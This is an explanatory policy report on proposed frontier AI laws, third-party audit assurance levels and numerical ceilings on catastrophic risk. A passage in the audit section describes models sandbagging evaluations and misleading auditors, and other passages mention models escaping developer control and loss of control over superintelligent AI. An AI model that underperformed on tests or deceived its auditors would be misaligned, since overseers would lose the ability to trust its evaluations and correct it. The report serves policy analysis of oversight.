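The definition does not specify a required confidence c, and this can decide the result. Suppose a verifier is 90% sure that the model's chance of causing the pandemic is 0.1% a year, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are badly flawed and the true figure is 20%. The average is:

**0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%**

That is just over the 2% limit, so the model fails. A second verifier with the same evidence might use its best estimate of 0.1%, find an expected harm of $10 billion, and pass the model by a wide margin. The first approach seems better, because the people exposed to the pandemic bear the risk that the best estimate is wrong. The bill refers to "probability" but doesn't specify which approach to use.

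A verifier applying for a license would have to submit a plan with the tests, measurements and methods it intended to use, and the Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could settle how to treat doubt, how to value a life and which benefits count. If they didn't, a developer could look for the verifier whose methods suited it best.

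A developer would need a verifier only if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would have to publish reports about it, but nobody would have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks.

A verifier would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, covering models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to issue a further report within seven days.

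The House bill would not clearly require the company to pass the balancing test. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, or file and publish the required reports, but none for failing the test itself. The Under Secretary would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close part of this gap. Without such rules, a company could receive a report that its model's risks outweighed its benefits, publish a redacted copy, and keep selling the model. The report would still put pressure on the company, and a court could use it as evidence after a disaster.

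Verifiers would have a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But a mistake may stay hidden, since a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe will usually run for years without one. And someone harmed by an approved model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

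### What triggers an emergency order

The bill relies on a separate power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, including one from a smaller company. A verifier must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model fails the balancing test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the Secretary can also act without a referral.

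The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. A "present" catastrophic risk could therefore be a risk that exists now, even if the harm is years away, whereas in ordinary speech a danger is imminent if the harm is about to happen.

The two interpretations would lead to different results in the pandemic example. The 1% risk is certainly present, so under the broad interpretation the Secretary could suspend the model even though it passes the balancing test, because the emergency power does not refer to benefits. Under the narrow interpretation, the Secretary could not act even if the risk rose to 5% and the model failed the balancing test, unless someone appeared close to using it for an attack. This would leave many dangerous models outside the emergency power, since the first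 sign of an attack might come too late for the Secretary to act.

An order would come in two stages. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could act without notice if the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof.

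To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order. The order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A court could overturn it if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but could not substitute its own view of the evidence for the Secretary's. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

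Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a model's safeguards have a flaw that would let amateurs build a biological weapon, and need a month to find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably suspend the model during that month. If the flaw turned out not to exist, the Secretary would have to lift the suspension.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Dario Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they "do not meet high standards of safety" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Under such a rule, the developer would normally have to show that its model meets the standard.

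The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month was less definite, offering legislators several options for blocking or deterring unsafe models. Under one, a government agency could act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. The agency could also act if the developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator had lacked the time or access to evaluate the model properly. The remedies included fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation.

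Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

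The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

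In the example of the possible flaw, the department would have to go to court with a 40% chance that the danger was real. A judge who wanted proof that the flaw existed would refuse to block the model, since 40% does not meet the ordinary civil test of "more likely than not". Another judge might decide that a 40% chance of such a flaw is itself a foreseeable and imminent risk, and block the model. SB 1047's definition of reasonable assurance left the same question open, but here the ambiguity would hurt the government, because the model would stay available until the government won its case.

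Critics also objected to the draft's evaluators, who could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override some state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter later. Hashim thought some parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, though, including those on companies' security and the risks of automating AI research.

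Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how American courts already handle urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. But he accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. He also pointed out that the harm thresholds came from California law and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

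In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and rejects the comparison. He argues that workplace and chemical accidents are limited in size, so a court can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also worries that the evaluator, whom the developer would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

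Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable. Even Hashim, who thinks the company put its business interests first, describes it as the target of a capricious executive branch. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If a model earned $100 million a day, a hostile official with little evidence could cost its developer $4.5 billion in 45 days.

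But the FRONTIER Act has several protections that don't require a judge to approve each order first. The Secretary would have to give reasons, inform Congress within three days, and find materially different facts before issuing a second provisional order against the same activity. The bill would also prevent other officials, including the President, from using different powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A good compromise might be to let the Secretary act first and have a court review the order within days. That would limit the harm from abuse without leaving a possibly dangerous model available during the court's review.

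### The Senate draft and later revisions

A third proposal comes from Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on their talks in September. Two Senate aides told Reuters that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

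A duty of care, like the reasonable care standard in SB 1047, would not settle what happens when a careful company still faces a 40% chance of a serious flaw. The power to block releases matters more in such cases, and the senators had not agreed how strong that power should be or who should run the safety tests. If a company sued over a blocked release, the result would depend on whether the government had to prove the model unsafe or only show that its judgement was reasonable.

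Anthropic has changed its position since the leak. Cimino called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On November 30, Amodei published what he called an early outline of possible legislation. He now wants government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

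He also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the risk is not imminent. He asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This is much closer to the FRONTIER Act than the October draft was, and in one respect stronger, because a model could pose an unacceptable risk long before anyone was about to misuse it. But he does not define "unacceptable" or say who would have to prove it.

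He also suggests a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Every developer would have to wait whatever its tests showed, so the rule would not depend on conclusive evidence. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A fixed delay is easy to enforce and gives evaluators time to look for problems, but it does not settle what should happen if they are still unsure when it ends.

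The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

A federal law may also limit what states can do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law among the statutes the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. Under the bill, states could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, outside verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The bill would not clearly stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York once planned to do. Anthropic's October draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic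 risk.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose that after the month of investigation, experts still see a 40% chance that the model's safeguards have the flaw. The table lists the rules from most to least cautious, with the unfinished Senate draft last.

| Text | What someone must show | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | It should not go ahead, but the developer decides |
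| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary needs adequate evidence of a present or impending risk, then a written finding | The Secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days, and perhaps longer |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed verifier must judge whether benefits outweigh the risk | It may fail the assessment but stay on the market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer must follow its own published framework | It stays on the market unless the framework forbids this |
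| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department must convince a court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | It probably stays on the market |
| Senate draft | The government must judge the model unsafe, by a test not yet public | It depends on the final text |

The order would change if developers wrote stricter frameworks. A company that promised under SB 53 to withdraw any model with a 1 in 10 chance of such a flaw would have to withdraw this one, and the state could fine it for refusing. The EU code, in turn, could provide almost no protection if a company chose a tiny margin. In both cases the public depends on developers to set strict rules for themselves before they know what they will have to give up to follow them.

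Evidence can also be inconclusive because nobody has evaluated the model properly. Anthropic's June framework addressed this best because it would have let an agency block further releases if an evaluator had too little time or access. The government would have had to prove only that the developer had failed to allow a proper evaluation, not that the model was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusing access would cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company might pay to protect a model worth billions. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to cooperate, but the model could stay on the market in the meantime.

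## What auditors mean by levels of assurance

Audit assurance is an independent auditor's confidence that a company's claims are accurate. Most auditors check a statement that someone else has made, such as a company's accounts or carbon emissions figure, and report how far readers can rely on it. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have a broader job, because they would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

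### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in many countries follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* when they examine anything other than historical accounts. The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance by how much "engagement risk" remains, meaning the risk that the auditor approves a statement that is materially wrong. An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the statement.

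To give reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level by studying how the company produced its statement, working out where serious errors could arise, and testing for them. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the statement is fair in all material respects.

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. Much of the work is usually questioning staff and checking that figures are consistent. The work must still raise readers' confidence meaningfully, and an auditor who finds signs of a serious error must investigate further. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

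Suppose a developer ran 460 safety tests on a model but reported only 400, leaving out 60 with bad results. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the testing team, read its summary and confirm that the totals add up. These checks would probably miss the omission. An auditor giving reasonable assurance might pick 30 tests at random from the raw logs and look for each one in the report, which would have about a 99% chance of turning up at least one missing test.

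ISAE 3000 gives no percentage for either limited or reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and have to rely partly on judgement.

### An accurate report of a dangerous model

Suppose a developer publishes a report saying that its model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that kills more than 1,000 people in the next year. An auditor finds that the company ran the tests it describes, followed its stated method and left out nothing important. The auditor gives a clean opinion with reasonable assurance. This opinion gives readers better grounds for believing that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

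Conversely, if a company with a harmless model says it tested every version but tested only half, an auditor should refuse to give its report a clean opinion.

The general form of a confidence standard is P(risk ≤ r | evidence) ≥ c. Audit assurance concerns a different probability:

**P(the company's statement is accurate | audit evidence)**

In the mid-2024 drafts of SB 1047, "reasonable assurance" was about the danger from the model itself. The developer in the first example could have received reasonable assurance from its auditor and still broken that law.

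The two probabilities are connected when the developer's statement is about safety. Suppose a developer says it is 90% sure that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, and an auditor is 95% sure that this assessment is sound. If outsiders assume that the risk is above the limit whenever the auditor is wrong, they can be 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, sure that it is below the limit. The audit helps them decide how far to trust the developer's 90% figure, but does not raise that figure to 95%.

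However, an auditor might not be able to accept this job. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria for judging a statement, reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. If experts put the same risk at 1%, 5% and 30%, no such criteria exist. An auditor can much more easily confirm that a company carried out certain tests or followed its own release procedure.

### Four levels for frontier AI

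Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of assurance levels designed for AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to verify what developers say and to evaluate the developers' systems and practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The paper's 48 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, though not all of them endorse every claim.

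The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not it is favorable to the company. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Scope and access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, mostly through its programming interface, plus a little internal information | The company's statements are largely true |
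| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practices, with partial access to internals, safety cases, records and staff | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All the company's activities, with full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
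| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, including its hardware, with inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues warn that readers may take an auditor's correct conclusion about one product as a verdict on the company. For example, a developer might sell a carefully protected chatbot while its own researchers use a more capable model with no safeguards.

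An AAL-1 auditor would test several versions of the chatbot, with some of its filters on and off, and after three weeks might report finding no evidence that the chatbot can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would know about the internal model only if the company mentioned it. Some professions would not count such a limited check as an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it is better than relying on the company's word alone.

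At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice. The auditor would probably learn of the internal model if the company had just been careless about it, but a company determined to hide the model could still do so.

An AAL-3 auditor would follow training runs and releases as they happen and compare them with records of the company's computing power. A large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in those records. The remaining danger is sophisticated fraud, such as tampering with the monitoring. The paper concedes that people who expect a company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

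AAL-4 is for those people, and borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several separate teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of chips to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The company would also offer rewards to whistleblowers. Auditors should then be able to find even small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

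The differences between assurance levels matter even when a company is honest. When Anthropic unknowingly left its biological weapons filters off for contractors, an AAL-1 auditor testing the public product would have found the filters working. At AAL-2, the result would have depended on whether the auditor's sample included the contractors' conversations. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would have had a much better chance of catching the problem early.

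Models can deceive auditors too, and the levels deal with this less fully than with deception by companies. At AAL-2, auditors should use access to a model's internals to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. At AAL-3, they should study those internals comprehensively, but the paper still lists unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a source of doubt. An auditor could therefore be nearly certain that a company is honest even though a model is misleading them both.

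### Who should reach which level, and when

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, by which they mean systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could be defined as those that, in the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

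They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. Nobody yet had a dependable way to account for all of a company's computing power, or to let outsiders inspect valuable models without risking theft. One promising method runs tests inside a sealed part of a chip, so the company cannot see the auditor's questions and the auditor cannot copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

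This timetable leaves a gap, because AAL-2 assumes that companies do not mislead their auditors, and the companies whose models pose the greatest risk may have the strongest reasons to do so. AAL-2 would still be a large improvement on self-assessment, but governments should not treat it as protection against a company willing to lie.

### What Illinois and the White House require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the act requires independent third parties to audit developers' safety practices every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the act as the first state law of its kind and says the audits start in 2028.

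An audit of safety practices examines what a company does, so a developer could pass even if its models were dangerous. The level of assurance also matters, because unless the state or the auditing profession sets one, a few weeks of document review and a year of close inspection could both count as the annual audit.

The other commitment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

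- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

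The accord originally had no dates. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the standards its controls must meet.

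The accord covers whether controls work, which is a separate question from whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and it does, the control works as intended, but one dangerous request in ten still gets through.

The accord also does not specify how rigorous the audits must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because a firm that helped to design a company's controls could assess its own work.

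### Finding auditors and paying them

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. An audit can require knowledge of AI evaluation, information security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for each part. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company, while specialists would have to disclose any they own. They also propose an accreditation scheme and training for academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

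These measures will take time, and a legal requirement could create demand for auditors faster than good ones become available. The authors acknowledge this risk and warn that asking for the impossible encourages people to cut corners. They want regular public reports on how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality, so that legislators can set realistic requirements.

Auditors may also avoid the most dangerous systems because they fear lawsuits they cannot afford. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for every harm.

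Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors, which Brundage and colleagues agree has caused repeated problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They call for standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. For the lower levels, Brundage and colleagues want research into alternatives and hope for progress by the end of 2026.

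Other professions limit the share of income an auditor may receive from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its income equally from auditing the six companies in the accord would get about 17% from each. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

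Their main safeguard against lenient auditors is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. This is probably their most important proposal, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence have little chance of spotting a weak audit. But it needs legislation, and until that passes they rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

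### What to audit against

Even a well-paid and fully independent auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. For now, they would combine regulations, international standards, best practice and the company's own commitments, and ask experts to fill the gaps.

A company's own commitments are the easiest of these to audit, but such audits would share SB 53's weakness: a company that made a strict promise could get a worse report than one that made a vague promise.

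Detailed common criteria would reduce this problem, but companies would work towards the criteria and might neglect dangers they do not cover. The paper therefore proposes fixing the goals and letting the methods change as models do. Auditors would choose their own tests instead of accepting the company's, and an audit result would lapse if the model or its safeguards changed significantly.

They would also have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least for anything the auditor asks to see.

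Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a limit on how much risk may remain. They mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum risk in each area and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. Auditors could then judge developers against a limit the developers had not chosen, but would still need a reliable way to measure the risk.

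## Numerical ceilings on the probability of catastrophe

A risk ceiling is a numerical value for r, the amount of risk that may remain. Few people have proposed one for frontier AI, and their proposals are hard to compare because they cover different harms and use different units.

| Source | Ceiling | Harm | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | Human extinction | Per year, without specifying whether for each system or for the world |
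| Wasil and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | AI-enabled biological weapons; widespread loss of control | Not specified |
| Buhl and colleagues | 1 in 10 million | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | Per model per year |
| Koessler and colleagues | Left open | For example, a stated amount of damage from cybercrime | Increase in likelihood caused by a model |
| Max Tegmark | None, but companies would have to calculate the probability | Loss of control over a superintelligent AI | Per attempt to control it |

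Wasil, Buhl and their colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations, but Russell means his as a real limit and has argued for it.

### Russell's argument

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, set out his reasoning in an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. It has four steps:

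1. Society accepts a chance of a nuclear meltdown of about 1 in 10 million per year.
2. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, at 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion.
3. The people who build AI think the real risk is far higher. The article lists estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei.
4. AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

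Russell does not show the arithmetic for the last step. It works if the risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly a 10% chance spread over a century. But the estimates in the third step have no time limit, and Amodei's was for catastrophic harm to humanity, which could fall short of extinction.

A more recent estimate is easier to convert. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that figure from an Anthropic safety researcher, for the next ten years. If the risk is exactly 10% and the same every year, the yearly risk is:

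**1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%**

That is about 1 million times Russell's looser ceiling and 10 million times his stricter one.

Russell's starting figure for nuclear plants is stricter than the limits regulators use. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the risk of damage to a reactor's core. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Russell has used different figures. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports his example as a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown.

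Designers of some newer reactors estimate core damage rates close to 1 in 10 million, though the law does not require rates that low. The historical record is much worse. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

If Russell had started from the American limit and made the same adjustment for extinction, his ceiling would be 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, a thousand times looser.

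Russell lowers the nuclear figure by a factor of only 10 to 100, a small adjustment given how much worse human extinction would be than a meltdown. A United Nations-backed study estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, 2 million times as many. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the American limit of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 20 billion, which is 200 times stricter than Russell's looser ceiling.

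Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. Under a Dutch rule that Koessler and colleagues discuss, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit so small that no evidence could support it. Safety regulators also disagree about where to set limits. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

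Russell's nuclear figure may be too strict, and his adjustment for deaths may be too lenient. His ceiling is a reasonable choice within a very wide range, but it doesn't follow from how society treats nuclear power.

Russell's second argument, a comparison with asteroids, avoids these problems. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Musk and Sam Altman. He said the risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids", and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

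The number is about right for asteroids, since the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. The comparison also gives people a sense of scale, because a technology at this ceiling would roughly double a danger hardly anyone worries about. But people never agreed to the risk from asteroids, and they pay astronomers to help reduce it, so the existence of that risk doesn't show that a company may add another of the same size.

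Russell's broader conclusion doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Even if extinction were no worse than core damage at a single American reactor, so that the limit was 1 in 10,000 per year, a yearly risk of 1.05% would be more than 100 times too high. Anyone defending current AI development against Russell therefore has to argue that the experts' estimates are much too high, or that the benefits justify a risk nobody would accept from a power station.

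Russell wants developers to show before release that their systems meet the limit, and he wants a different limit for each kind of harm. According to *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, he suggested that an AI impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. In February 2026, NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quoted him urging governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", but he gave no figures. According to AInauten's *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?* (2026), his June essay in the Guardian called for licensing and minimum safety standards.

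### Per model, per company or for the world

The nuclear limit applies to each reactor, and Russell doesn't specify whether his ceiling applies to each AI system. A worldwide limit makes more sense for extinction, because it can happen only once and it doesn't matter to the victims whose system caused it. To apply such a limit, a regulator would have to divide it among developers:

**worldwide risk ≤ number of models × risk per model**

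The chance that at least one model fails is almost equal to the sum of the models' individual risks if those risks are small and the models fail independently. The chance is lower than the sum if a shared flaw would make many models fail together. It can be higher only if the risk estimates omit something, such as a disaster caused by several companies' models interacting.

Suppose 50 frontier models are in use. To keep the worldwide risk below 1 in 100 million per year, each model would have to stay below 1 in 5 billion. If ten companies had five models each, each company's limit would be 1 in a billion. But if the regulator allowed every model a risk of 1 in 100 million, the worldwide risk could reach 1 in 2 million.

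The same method makes it possible to compare Russell's ceiling with the example from Buhl and colleagues. With 50 models, the worldwide limits are:

**Buhl and colleagues: 50 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in 200,000 per year**

**Russell: 1 in 100,000,000 per year**

Russell's ceiling looks 500 times stricter, but the harms are very different. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

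**Buhl and colleagues: 1/200,000 × 1,000 = 0.005**

**Russell: 1/100,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80**

By this measure, Russell's ceiling is 16,000 times more permissive. The gap would be smaller if the events in the other example killed many more than 1,000 people, but it would close only if they killed 16 million on average. A single ceiling therefore can't describe how cautious a society is. A society needs a series of limits for disasters of different sizes, as in the Dutch rule, and has to decide how quickly the limits should fall as the number of deaths rises.

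The period a ceiling covers also matters, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century. Some risks don't fit a yearly limit well. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) separates yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. If the main danger comes when someone first switches on a superintelligent system, a yearly average would hide that almost all of the risk falls on one day.

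### The Compton constant

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI.

The name comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would start a runaway fusion reaction in the air and destroy all life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, described the episode to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said he had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of such a reaction were "slightly less" than 1 in 3 million.

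Other versions of the story have different numbers. Buck's own article put the limit at about 3 in a million. In the paper that introduced the term, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues put it at 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest.

The physicists also didn't rely on a probability in their published reasoning. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues argued that burning air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They could argue this because they understood the relevant physics. Nobody has comparable equations for how a superintelligent AI would behave, so a company that calculated its Compton constant today would have to rely much more on judgement.

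Tegmark thinks companies should do the calculation anyway. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He estimated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. He also hopes that a figure agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for shared safety rules. He proposes no maximum for the Compton constant, so a company that calculated 30% and published the result would have done what he asks.

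The unit is one attempt to control a superintelligent AI. Engels and colleagues show how to convert this to a risk over time. If p is the chance of failure in each attempt, τ is the time between attempts, and any failure is permanent, then:

**P(people still in control after time t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)**

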